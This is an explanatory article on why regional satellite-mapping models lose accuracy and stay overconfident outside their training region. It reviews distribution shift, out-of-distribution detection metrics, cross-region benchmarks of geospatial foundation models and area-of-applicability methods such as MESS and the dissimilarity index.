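# Keeping regional satellite-mapping models within the domain of their training data

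## Why does a model trained in one region predict confidently in another?

Satellite-based mapping predicts a property of the land, such as land cover, crop type or biomass, for every pixel in an area from satellite images and other gridded data. The images cover the whole planet, but the labels, the known answers used to fit a model, mostly come from national or continental programmes with their own crops, calendars and legends. So people fit a model in a region that has labels and run it in regions that lack them. The model can compute a prediction from any set of pixel values, so the map is complete wherever it is run, and nothing in the map marks the places unlike anything in the training data.

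### A crop model away from home

In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) ran a published crop model, unchanged, on 37 scenes in 12 countries of the Americas and Europe. The model is a version of Prithvi, a geospatial foundation model from NASA and IBM. Developers pretrain these networks on large amounts of Earth observation data, then adapt them to particular mapping tasks. This version was adapted using about 5,000 labelled samples, all from the United States.

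The model's input variables, or predictors, are six spectral bands on three dates, which gives 18 numbers for each 30-metre pixel. Other maps use predictors such as vegetation indices, elevation or mean temperature. The model assigns each pixel to one of 13 classes, including corn, soybeans, winter wheat, forest, open water and "other". Training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The training domain is the range and combinations of conditions in the training samples.

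A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the image. A final layer then converts the embedding into one score per class. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) use the simplest arrangement, freezing the pretrained network and training only a linear layer on top. Two images with similar embeddings get similar scores, even if they look very different to a person.

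Developers usually estimate a model's error by cross-validation, in which they split the labelled data into parts, train on all but one, measure the error on the part left out, and repeat. The estimate depends heavily on how they split the data. A random split often puts a test point a few metres from a training point, while a spatial split holds out whole areas. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, simulated 500 sample points in 50 clusters across Europe, with a target variable between 0 and 1. The typical error (root mean squared) was 0.021 under random cross-validation and 0.039 when they held out entire clusters. Neither figure measures the error on kinds of land that nobody sampled.

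### What changes at the border

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the predictors, P(X), differs between regions, while their relation to the labels, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Model Generalization in Deep Learning Applications for Land Cover Mapping* (2020) illustrates this by plotting the values of every band of the European Sentinel-2 satellites by continent. Each continent had a fairly distinctive profile. South America has more rainforest than Europe, for instance, so a model trained on European forests will have had few training examples of the canopy there, although "forest" is still the correct label.

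New-class shift occurs when the new region contains classes absent from the training labels. A model trained on farmland has no correct label for a city, an example from an early paper on the problem, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Satellite Image Classification* (Gawlikowski, Kruspe and colleagues, 2021). Accuracy figures can fail to reflect this kind of shift. Kolluru and colleagues excluded from their scoring every reference pixel whose class had no counterpart among the model's 13 classes. This is fair to the model, but the map still shows a crop or land-cover label on those pixels.

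Concept shift means that the same input has different labels in different regions. Land use is especially prone to it. Land cover is the physical material on the surface, which a sensor can observe, whereas land use is what people do there. Establishing land use takes socioeconomic analysis, according to *Identification of Deforestation Areas in the Amazon Rainforest Using Change Detection Models* (2025). Grass may be pasture in one district and a military training ground in the next. *Enabling Country-Scale Land Cover Mapping with Meter-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2022) describes a subtler case, in which irrigated fields in the mountains of northwestern China can resemble mountain forest in winter, in both spectrum and texture. If one region supplies the fields and another the forest, the same pixel values need different labels.

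Real transfers combine these shifts. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026) trained models on maize, rice and wheat in the United States and tested them in India, and vice versa. The two countries share these crop classes but differ in crop calendars and farming practices, so one variant of the experiment dropped the features that record the timing of the season. Prithvi's crop model has a related weakness. Kolluru and colleagues ran it without dates or coordinates, so a green first image could be winter wheat under one calendar and a half-grown summer crop under another.

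Papers use inconsistent terms for these shifts. Many call new-class shift "semantic shift", *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that computer vision often uses "concept" and "semantic" interchangeably, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classifies a newly added class as "label shift". It is therefore safer to check what a paper changed than to rely on the term it uses.

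Shifts also differ in size. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, count a new region or season imaged by the same satellite as a small ("near") shift and a new sensor or platform as a large ("far") one. Lehmann and colleagues count a distinctly different region as far. The first convention is more useful for regional maps, since most of them keep the same satellite and change only the place. By that convention, a near shift can still ruin a map, and it is harder to detect than a far one because the differences are subtler.

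### Why the confidence stays high

Most neural classifiers end in a softmax, a formula that turns the class scores s₁ to s_K into K probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

The probabilities always sum to one, and users read the largest as the model's confidence. There is no remainder for "none of these".

In an invented example, a model classifies land as forest, maize or pasture using two features, greenness in the dry season (g) and the change in greenness between seasons (c). Training has produced the scores 5g − 2c for forest, 5c − g for maize and a constant 1 for pasture. Oil palm does not occur in the training region. It is evergreen and dense, so its g is slightly higher than that of natural forest and its c is slightly lower.

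| Pixel | g | c | Forest score | Maize score | Pasture score | Confidence in "forest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural forest | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Oil palm plantation | 0.90 | 0.05 | 4.4 | −0.65 | 1.0 | 96% |
| Same direction, twice as far out | 1.80 | 0.10 | 8.8 | −1.3 | 1.0 | over 99.9% |

For the plantation, the three exponentials are 81.5, 0.5 and 2.7, and 81.5 divided by their sum of 84.7 gives 96%. The model is more confident about the plantation than about real forest. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from all three would not change the percentages. If all the scores were very low, a sign that the pixel matched no class well, the percentages would not show it.

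The last row of the table illustrates a theorem from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). If almost any input to a ReLU network is multiplied by a growing factor, the network's top class probability approaches 100%. ReLU units pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there, and the gap between the top score and the others then keeps growing. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in that region. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way of softening confidence, does not prevent the effect.

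It is less clear how much Hein and colleagues' proof matters for satellite maps. As they acknowledge, image values have upper and lower limits, so no pixel can be infinitely far from the training data, and the proof does not cover transformers such as Prithvi. High confidence far from the training data also depends on the network's design. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training points, approach equal class probabilities instead. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability dominates far from the data.

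The plantation in the second row is probably the more typical failure, and it involves no great distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains the mechanism with a classifier for cats and dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has the features that tell the two apart. Training rewards only features that separate the training classes. A model that only has to separate forest, maize and pasture doesn't need to detect planted rows, so its embedding may not record them, even though they would distinguish oil palm from natural forest.

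A catch-all class doesn't reliably prevent confident errors on unfamiliar images. Prithvi's crop model has an "other" class, but when Kolluru and colleagues gave it images of Kearney, Nebraska, from outside the growing season, that class grew from under 1% of the scene to 39%, with a mean confidence of 0.77, and practically none of those pixels belonged to it. Li and colleagues found that an extra class works only for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the examples used to train it.

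Random forests have no softmax, but they can also predict confidently outside their training data. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sends a pixel through yes-or-no splits to an end point and returns the average of the training values there. Suppose a biomass model has training sites with 500 to 1,500 mm of annual rain, and the highest rainfall split in any tree is at 1,400 mm. A pixel with 4,000 mm then reaches the same end points as an otherwise identical pixel with 1,500 mm and gets the same prediction. No prediction can exceed the largest training value. Meyer and Pebesma plot a simple case in which the prediction curve is flat beyond the last training point and the usual prediction interval does not widen.

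### What the crop model reported

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. At Kearney, with well-timed images, the crop model was almost perfectly calibrated, with a mean confidence of 0.846 and an accuracy of 0.844. At Giurgiu in Romania, also with well-timed images, confidence was 0.62 and accuracy was 0.43. Errors in the European reference map may explain some of that gap. With off-season images of Giurgiu, accuracy fell to 0.19, but confidence only fell to 0.61.

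Kolluru and colleagues focus more on Urbana, Illinois, where off-season images cut accuracy from 0.76 to 0.10 but confidence only from 0.78 to 0.57. A user with both maps might notice that drop in confidence, but a user in a new region has only one map. Off-season images of Thizy-les-Bourgs in France produced a mean confidence of 0.56, almost the same as Urbana's, with an accuracy of 0.53. A user therefore couldn't tell from a confidence of just under 0.6 whether a map was right about half the time or a tenth of the time.

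### Scoring a detector

A safeguard therefore needs a signal other than raw confidence, or at least a test of whether confidence is good enough. Researchers call data in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. A detector scores how unusual each sample is, and researchers commonly use two numbers to summarise how well these scores separate ID from OOD data.

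AUROC is the probability that a random OOD sample scores as more unusual than a random ID sample. Suppose four ID pixels score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD pixels score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The OOD pixel scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Random scoring would give about 0.5. Ekim and colleagues withheld one class at a time from a European land-use dataset and tried to detect it. Their detector's AUROC was 1.00 for seas and lakes and 0.56 for highways.

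FPR95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the positive class, so the same scores can give different values depending on which class is positive. With only four pixels in each group, catching 95% means catching all four. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold must be 0.4 to catch every OOD pixel, and the detector wrongly flags one of the four ID pixels, giving an FPR95 of 25%. If ID is the positive class, the detector must accept every pixel scoring up to 0.6, including two of the four OOD pixels, which gives an FPR95 of 50%.

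Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat in-distribution (ID) images as the positive class, some treat out-of-distribution (OOD) images as positive, and some never state their choice. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) adds that papers cite results from others that use the opposite convention. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 can differ. Li and colleagues treat ID as positive, so their average FPR95 of over 60% for confidence-type scores means that most OOD images were accepted as ID.

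### Unfamiliar or wrong

These results measure whether a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs, but someone using a crop map wants to know whether the predicted crop is right. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how much the two differ by simulating a perfect detector, one that rejects every out-of-distribution (OOD) image and accepts every in-distribution image. They applied it to two types of network and 27 sets of OOD photographs. When the OOD photographs showed classes absent from training, which is the most favourable case for OOD detection, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in over half the runs, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. Under covariate shift, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions. For example, moderately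 brightening the photographs lowered one network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all of them would discard four right answers for each wrong one.

The crop model shows the same divergence within single scenes. Every pixel in an off-season image is unfamiliar input, but crop classes kept only 12–19% of their in-season F1 score (a measure that combines missed pixels and false alarms), while land-cover classes such as open water kept 66–93%. Lakes look much the same in most months, but a mask based purely on unfamiliarity would remove them along with the crops.

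Methods tuned for one question also tend to do worse on the other. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which techniques optimised for OOD detection were poor at detecting wrong predictions, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for evaluating the two jointly. Guérin and colleagues would judge every safeguard by the errors it catches. They are right about the goal, and the calculation is easy on a labelled benchmark. Where a country has no labels, mapmakers cannot count errors, but they can still compute how far its pixels lie from the training data before any field visit.

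## How much accuracy is lost outside the training region?

When the new region has labels, researchers can count the errors there, and several groups did so in 2025 and 2026. Their results range from no clear loss to a loss of about half the score. They vary partly because the models and land differ, and partly because the groups compared the new region with different things.

### An average over five kinds of shift

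In *EarthShift*, the broadest test, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) scored 8 geospatial foundation models on 11 tasks, pairing a dataset that matches the training conditions with one that departs from them. The models did about 20% worse on the shifted data, regardless of their architecture, size or training method. An earlier version of the abstract put the loss at 15–20%. Neither version specifies whether the loss is relative, which would lower a score of 0.80 to 0.64, or in percentage points, which would lower it to 0.60.

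The 20% figure averages over five kinds of shift, including new time periods, places, scales and sensors, so geographic loss needs to be tested separately. When Doerksen and Kerner retrained all of each model's weights on the task, the top three models each came first on only one or two kinds of shift, so the best model for a new sensor may not be the best for a new country. On *GeoCrossBench*, a benchmark for changes of satellite, every model tested lost 5–25% when it received additional spectral bands at test time, which is one part of the sensor problem.

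Doerksen and Kerner rank their models by effective robustness, written ρ. In computer vision, the term usually means a model's score on shifted data minus the score that its performance on familiar data would predict:

$$\rho = S_{\text{OOD}} - \beta(S_{\text{ID}})$$

Here β is a trend fitted to a set of reference models. A high ρ means that a model loses less accuracy than the trend predicts, but the model isn't necessarily accurate. Suppose reference models that score 80% on familiar data typically score 60% on shifted data, and those that score 90% typically score 70%. A new model that scores 90% and 70% has a ρ of zero. One that scores 80% and 65% has a ρ of 5 points, but it's still the worse choice for the new region because it's less accurate there.

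### Harder land or a failed transfer?

A model may score lower in a new region because the region is harder to map. Small fields, frequent cloud and mixed cropping would trouble any model, including one trained on the spot. Let S(A→B) be the score of a model trained in region A and tested in region B. The total drop then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{S_{A\to A}-S_{A\to B}}_{\text{total drop}}=\underbrace{S_{A\to A}-S_{B\to B}}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{S_{B\to B}-S_{A\to B}}_{\text{transfer loss}}$$

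In an invented example, a model scores 85% on the large, flat fields where it was trained and 60% on hillside terraces. If a model trained on the terraces scores 65% there, 20 of the 25 lost points are due to the terraces being harder to map, and 5 are transfer loss, the accuracy lost by using a model trained elsewhere. A user who needs 80% accuracy should still withhold the map, but paying for local labels would gain only 5 points. If the local model had scored 84%, transfer loss would account for 24 of the 25 points, and local labels would be well worth the money.

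To separate the two, researchers need a model trained in the new region, preferably with a similar number of labels and the same classes. Most of the recent tests don't include one.

The *PLANTEUR* benchmark (2026) comes closest to measuring how much accuracy crop-mapping models lose outside their training region. It covers six French overseas territories (Réunion, Guadeloupe, Martinique, Guyane, Mayotte and Saint-Martin), with 2,750 time series of satellite images and 4,506 km² of labelled parcels in seven classes, including sugarcane, banana and pineapple. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) offers a standard split, in which models can learn from labels in the territories where they are tested, and a leave-one-island-out split, in which they see no labels from the test island. According to Ai2's *A crop-mapping benchmark for the tropics*, every model lost roughly half its accuracy on an unseen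 island.

A harder task probably doesn't explain that loss, because both splits use the same territories and the same kind of label. Part of the loss may still come from differences in crops between islands. Réunion grows a lot of sugarcane and Martinique a lot of bananas, so leaving out an island can remove many of the training examples of its main crop. A model trained on a larger and more varied region might lose less accuracy.

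Ai2 also found that every method scored substantially lower on PLANTEUR than on PASTIS, an older benchmark for metropolitan France with labels from the same national land register. That gap looks more like a difference in difficulty than a loss from leaving the training region, since models can train on tropical labels in PLANTEUR and on mainland labels in PASTIS.

### Four American states

Shang, Das and Eldawy (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications*, tested three foundation models, Prithvi, SpectralGPT and SatMAE, in Iowa, North Carolina, California and Minnesota. They always trained and tested a model in the same state, using three separate areas of 800–1,300 km², one for training, one for selecting the best version of the model, and one for testing. In Iowa, for instance, they trained around Ames and tested around Sheldon and Sibley. The images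 showed six spectral bands at three points in the 2024 season.

The score for each class is its intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels both labelled and predicted as that class divided by the number labelled or predicted as it. If a crop covers 100 pixels and a model correctly marks 60 of them but also marks 20 others, the IoU is 60/120, or 50%. The table gives the average IoU over the crop classes present, in percent.

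| Model | Iowa | North Carolina | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi | 12.0 | 2.6 | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| SpectralGPT | 10.9 | 26.0 | 7.5 | 23.7 |
| SatMAE | 45.7 | not tested | not tested | 3.2 |

Shang and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on the most common crops and miss the rare ones. SpectralGPT's results in North Carolina fit this description. It scored 67% for cotton, 60% for soybeans and 49% for corn, but 5% for sorghum and zero for winter wheat. No model found any winter wheat in any state. Results elsewhere fit the pattern less well. In Iowa, SpectralGPT scored 31% for alfalfa and only 8% for corn.

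The low scores are real, but the benchmark can't show how much of them is due to geography. Shang and colleagues report no score for the area where each model was trained and none for a model trained in the test area, so there is no baseline for measuring a drop. They describe SpectralGPT as falling from 26% in North Carolina to 7% in California, but those figures come from two separately trained models on two different landscapes.

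Some of the failures probably have little to do with geography. Prithvi scored under 1% for open water in Minnesota, where SpectralGPT scored 75%. Lakes in one part of Minnesota look like lakes in another, so the likelier cause is how the researchers trained or adapted Prithvi. SatMAE scored 92% for both corn and soybeans in an unseen part of Iowa, but 14% for corn and 3% for soybeans in Minnesota. Shang and colleagues are checking whether a mix-up in class numbering explains the gap. They ran each model only once.

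Their second task shows how a score can change with the region even if a model's skill does not. The models had to mark pixels whose class changed between 2023 and 2024. All three had their highest F1 score in Minnesota (68–86%) and their lowest in California (19–27%). Farmers in the Corn Belt often alternate corn and soybeans, so many pixels change every year, while California's orchards and vineyards stay the same from year to year. A useless model that marks every pixel as changed would have an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of pixels that really changed. If p were 75% in Minnesota and 10% in California (invented figures), that model would score 86% in Minnesota and 18% in California.

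### Africa as the unseen continent

In *MMEarth-Bench*, Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) kept Africa out of the training data for five tasks: predicting aboveground biomass, soil nitrogen, soil organic carbon, soil pH and the presence of 100 mammal species. Each 1.6 km² tile comes with 12 kinds of data, including optical and radar images, elevation and climate. The African tiles formed a geographic test set. The researchers split the remaining tiles at random, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for a second test set from the same regions as the training data. They then trained eight pretrained models and two untrained ones on each task, three times each. On every task except biomass, all the pretrained models did worse in Africa than on the second test set.

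No model trained on African labels, so difficulty and transfer loss remain mixed together. The metric adds another complication. For the soil and biomass tasks, Gordon and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in the measurements that a model explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Soil organic carbon varies much less in the African samples (standard deviation 43 g/kg) than in the random test set (112 g/kg). A model with a typical error (RMSE) of 40 g/kg on both would therefore have an R² of 0.87 on the random set and 0.14 in Africa.

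A narrower spread of values can't explain the fall in R² for soil pH, because σ is similar in Africa (1.24) and elsewhere (1.30). Errors must have been larger in Africa. Biomass values vary less in Africa than elsewhere (σ is 66 against 100 tonnes per hectare), which should have lowered R², so if R² held up, the errors must have been smaller in Africa.

Biomass may have transferred so well partly because Gordon and colleagues spread the biomass tiles roughly evenly over the world's biomes, so the models could learn from savannas and tropical forests on other continents. The soil measurements come from field campaigns, which sampled the world much less evenly, and only 232 to 349 African tiles were available for each soil task. If this explanation is right, a continent with no labels can still lie mostly within the training domain.

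### One crop model on three continents

Kolluru and colleagues' test of the published Prithvi crop model shows most clearly what a user gets by downloading a model and running it unchanged. Overall accuracy is the share of scored pixels that match the reference map. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare crop counts as much as widespread forest.

| Region | Sites | Mean overall accuracy | Mean macro-F1 |
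|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.646 | 0.336 |
| South America | 7 | 0.552 | 0.188 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.457 | 0.162 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.402 | 0.245 |

Accuracy is 24 percentage points lower in Europe than in the United States, a relative drop of 38%. Ranked by macro-F1, however, Europe is second and Canada is last. A few land-cover classes dominate the Canadian scenes, so a model can classify most pixels there correctly and still miss most of the crops.

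Kolluru and colleagues present the four regions in order of increasing distance from the training data, but this order puts Canada farther from the United States than Bolivia is. Accuracy also falls in the same order, so the ordering isn't independent evidence that accuracy falls with distance.

The reference map changes along with the continent, and each map has its own errors and its own translation into the model's 13 classes. The US reference map, the government's Cropland Data Layer, also supplied the model's training labels, so the model may score higher in the United States partly by reproducing that map's mistakes. Kolluru and colleagues also suspect that badly timed images, which reduce accuracy about as much as a change of continent does, cause part of the apparent geographic loss. Accuracy also depends on how detailed the legend is. When they merged the 13 classes into 10 by joining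 those the model most often confused, accuracy rose at every site, by an average of 8.4 points, which is nearly the whole gap between the United States and South America.

The study has no locally trained model for comparison. Kolluru and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on local samples exceeded 80% accuracy within their own region, which suggests that much of Europe's 40% is transfer loss. But the comparison is rough because those classifiers mapped other places and used other classes.

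The quality of the reference data is disputed. Shang and colleagues criticise benchmarks based on farmers' declarations for systematic errors and instead use the Cropland Data Layer, which is itself made by classifying satellite images. *PLANTEUR* defends the French declarations, which are subject to random audits and financial penalties and have a claimed error rate below 0.3% by area. The declarations seem safer for measuring transfer, because a reference map made from satellite images can be wrong on the same pixels as the model being tested.

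### Does large-scale pretraining remove the need for a mask?

The argument for relying on pretraining is that no region should be new to a network already trained on images of the whole planet. Some evidence supports this. Gordon and colleagues found that pretraining on several kinds of data improved results under geographic shift, and that what the models had learned about Africa from unlabelled images seemed to help, especially for soil organic carbon and pH. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions*, built a dataset called DSGR to compare training methods across regions. Recent methods designed to generalise to new regions performed weakly. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the labelled images, became highly competitive when combined with CLIP, a general-purpose model pretrained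 on images and captions.

Training on labels from a wider range of places also helps. *Fields of The World* (2024) contains 70,462 samples of field boundaries from 24 countries. Models trained on it mapped boundaries in held-out countries better than models trained on less varied data. Both sets of models were tested on the same countries, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the result.

These comparisons show that one way of training beats another in a new region, but not that the winner does as well as a local model would. Direct measurements of that gap are less encouraging. Doerksen and Kerner found that geospatial foundation models were about as robust as general-purpose vision models, and even as models trained on labels alone. In Gordon and colleagues' African test, a network that started from random weights but used all 12 kinds of data ranked fourth of ten, ahead of Galileo,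 a foundation model pretrained on many of the same kinds of data. Kolluru and colleagues cite work in which frozen embeddings reached an R² near 0.80 for American corn and soybeans but performed far worse in Argentina and sub-Saharan Africa, where they did no better than simple spectral features.

Pretraining exposes a model to images of Africa, but the labels for the task still come from elsewhere, and no quantity of unlabelled images can correct for concept shift. Gordon and colleagues also suggest that retraining on data from the rest of the world may erase some of what a model had learned about Africa.

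Adapting the models to a new region improved results on all five tasks without using labels from that region. Before predicting, the network is trained to reconstruct the data available for a small batch of tiles, such as elevation or land cover. The adaptation did little for extreme values. The models still underestimated high biomass and high soil carbon, and in Africa the improvement shrank to about zero for the rarest values.

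Claims about any single model call for caution. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, audited 152 papers and found more than 40 cases in which two papers reported results at least 10 points apart for the same model and benchmark. Those gaps are as large as many of the geographic losses discussed here. Lehmann and colleagues also found that model rankings change substantially when they simulate disturbances in the images.

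On balance, pretraining makes a smaller loss more likely, but none of these tests shows a foundation model matching a local one in a region where it had no labels. Even a smaller average loss would hide differences between sites. Among Kolluru and colleagues' sites, Dimmitt in Texas scored 0.455 and Thizy-les-Bourgs in France scored 0.562 with well-timed images. A mask drawn along the American border would keep the Texan map and discard the better French one, so a useful mask has to depend on the conditions at each pixel.

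## How is a model's area of applicability calculated?

A mapmaker who masks by conditions rather than by borders has to measure how far each pixel's conditions are from those in the training data. Most methods treat the predictors as the axes of a space. If a model uses mean temperature and annual rain, each training site and map pixel is a point on a chart with those two axes. Prithvi's crop model has 18 axes. Places on different continents can share a point in predictor space, and a valley and a summit 5 km apart can be far apart in it. The calculation needs only the training data, the pixels' predictor values and sometimes the fitted model.

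### Simpler masks

Some mapmakers use expert judgement alone to decide which areas to mask. Meyer and Pebesma observe in the 2021 version of their paper that many global maps leave out Antarctica, probably because the models so obviously do not apply there. Mapmakers are less careful with other regions. For example, one global map of soil nematodes includes central Africa and northeast Asia, although it had no training data from either.

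*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes an R package that can measure how far each prediction location lies from the nearest training site. This distance on the ground is easy to compute and is a fair guide where conditions change gradually. But it fails in mountains, and relying on it would exclude a distant region whose climate and crops match the training data.

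A range mask instead records the lowest and highest training value of each predictor and rejects any pixel with a value outside these ranges. Chemists have long used such masks because they also apply models beyond their training data when they predict the properties of untested compounds. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) calls the range mask a bounding box and also describes the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, the hull is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. It follows the data more closely than the box does, but it becomes hard to compute as the number of predictors grows.

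Neither method can detect a gap within the training data. Suppose a model has six training sites, three of them cool and dry (9 °C and 500 mm of rain, 11 °C and 300 mm, 12 °C and 600 mm) and three warm and wet (20 °C and 1,400 mm, 21 °C and 1,700 mm, 23 °C and 1,500 mm). The table shows how three masks treat four new pixels. The last column gives a similarity score, explained below, where negative values mean "outside".

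| Pixel | Temperature | Rain | Range mask | Convex hull | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 11 °C | 500 mm | inside | inside | 33 |
| In the gap | 16 °C | 1,000 mm | inside | inside | 100 |
| Cool and wet | 10 °C | 1,600 mm | inside | outside | 33 |
| Hot | 27 °C | 1,000 mm | outside | outside | −29 |

The range mask includes the cool, wet pixel because some training sites are as cool and others are as wet, though none is both. The hull excludes that combination. Both methods include the pixel in the gap, although no training site is within 4 °C or 400 mm of it.

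The similarity score comes from the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS). Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010), in *The art of modelling range-shifting species*, developed it while predicting the spread of cane toads in Australia, to map where their models met climates absent from the training data. Silva, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Digital soil mapping including additional point sampling*, write out the formula. For predictor j, let p be the pixel's value, min and max the lowest and highest training values, and f the percentage of training points with a value below p. The pixel's score on that predictor is

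$$s_j=\begin{cases}100\,\dfrac{p-\min}{\max-\min} & f=0\\[2mm] 2f & 0<f\le 50\\[1mm] 2\,(100-f) & 50<f<100\\[1mm] 100\,\dfrac{\max-p}{\max-\min} & f=100\end{cases}$$

and its MESS value is the lowest of its scores. The hot pixel scores 100 × (23 − 27)/(23 − 9) = −29 on temperature, which becomes its MESS value even though its rainfall is typical. The size of a negative value shows how far the pixel lies beyond the range, and the software also maps which predictor is responsible.

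Inside the range, the score can be misleading. The pixel in the gap gets 100, the highest possible value, because half the training sites are cooler and half are warmer, and half are drier and half are wetter. The familiar pixel, which lies among the cool, dry sites, gets only 33. MESS scores each predictor separately and gives higher scores to values near the median, even if no site has them. Elith and colleagues warn that it does not detect changes in the correlations between predictors, which they consider critical to check separately.

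Researchers still use MESS, though often only its sign. *Estimating Geographical Variation in the Risk of Zoonotic Plasmodium knowlesi Infection* uses the sign to map interpolation and extrapolation in two colours. *Assessing the Potential Distribution of Eriocheir sinensis Under Climate Change*, on the Chinese mitten crab, states that a non-negative value means only that no single predictor is outside its range in the training data. Silva and colleagues went further when they mapped soil types in a small Brazilian watershed from Sentinel-2 images and terrain data. Based on MESS, they reported reliable outputs for 82.5% of the area, although the map's cross-validated accuracy was 49%.

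### The dissimilarity index

Meyer and Pebesma measure the distance from each pixel to its nearest training point, so a region with no training points counts as unfamiliar wherever it lies. Calculating their dissimilarity index (DI) takes four steps.

They begin by standardising the predictors, since a difference of 5 means something else in degrees than in millimetres. From each value they subtract the predictor's mean over the training data, then divide by its standard deviation there:

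$$x^{s}_{ij}=\frac{x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here i is a training point or pixel and j is a predictor. A categorical predictor, such as rock type, first becomes a set of yes-or-no variables. In the six-site example, the means are 16 °C and 1,000 mm and the standard deviations are 6 °C and 600 mm. The site at 12 °C and 600 mm therefore has standardized values of (−0.67, −0.67), and the pixel in the gap has values of (0, 0).

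Next, they multiply each standardised predictor by its importance in the fitted model, wⱼ:

$$x^{sw}_{ij}=w_j\,x^{s}_{ij}$$

For random forests, a predictor's importance is the increase in the model's squared error when that predictor's values are shuffled among the samples. If the model doesn't use a predictor, shuffling it doesn't change the error, so its weight is zero and differences in it add nothing to the distance. Only the ratios between the weights affect the final index, so multiplying all of them by ten would leave it the same.

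The distance between two points a and b is then the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance over all p predictors, and a new pixel k gets its distance to the nearest training point:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left(x^{sw}_{aj}-x^{sw}_{bj}\right)^2}\qquad\qquad d_k=\min_i\, d(k,i)$$

The published formula uses "arg min", which would return the nearest point itself. The surrounding text makes clear that it should be "min", which returns the distance to that point.

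Finally, they divide by the average distance between all pairs of the n training points:

$$\mathrm{DI}_k=\frac{d_k}{\bar d}\qquad\qquad \bar d=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<l} d(i,l)$$

A DI of 0 means the pixel's predictor values are identical to those of a training point. A DI of 1 means the distance from the pixel to its nearest training point equals the average distance between training points.

With equal weights, the average distance between the six sites is 1.72. The pixel in the gap lies 0.94 from its nearest site, which gives a DI of 0.55. The familiar pixel has a DI of 0.14, the hot one 0.62 and the cool, wet one 0.99. The index therefore separates the pixel in the gap from the familiar one, which the range mask, the hull and MESS did not do.

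The weights can change this order. If the model barely uses rain, giving it one-tenth the weight of temperature, the DI of the cool, wet pixel falls from 0.99 to 0.21, and the pixel counts as an ordinary cool one. This is reasonable if rain has little effect on the target, but if that was true only at the training sites, the weighting hides a real difference.

### From index to mask

A mask needs a cut-off, but Sahigara and colleagues found no strict rule for choosing one in the chemical literature. Meyer and Pebesma take theirs from cross-validation. They argue that the measured error applies to pixels that differ from the training data about as much as the held-out points did.

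They compute a DI for every training point in the same way as for a new pixel, with one change. The nearest neighbour has to come from another fold (held-out part), since the model did not see the point's own fold when predicting it:

$$\mathrm{DI}_i=\frac{1}{\bar d}\,\min_{l\,\notin\,\text{fold}(i)} d(i,l)$$

The threshold T is the largest of these values after removing outliers. An outlier is any value above the third quartile (Q₃) by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, the usual rule for the upper whisker of a boxplot:

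$$T=\max\left\{\mathrm{DI}_i:\ \mathrm{DI}_i\le Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)\right\}$$

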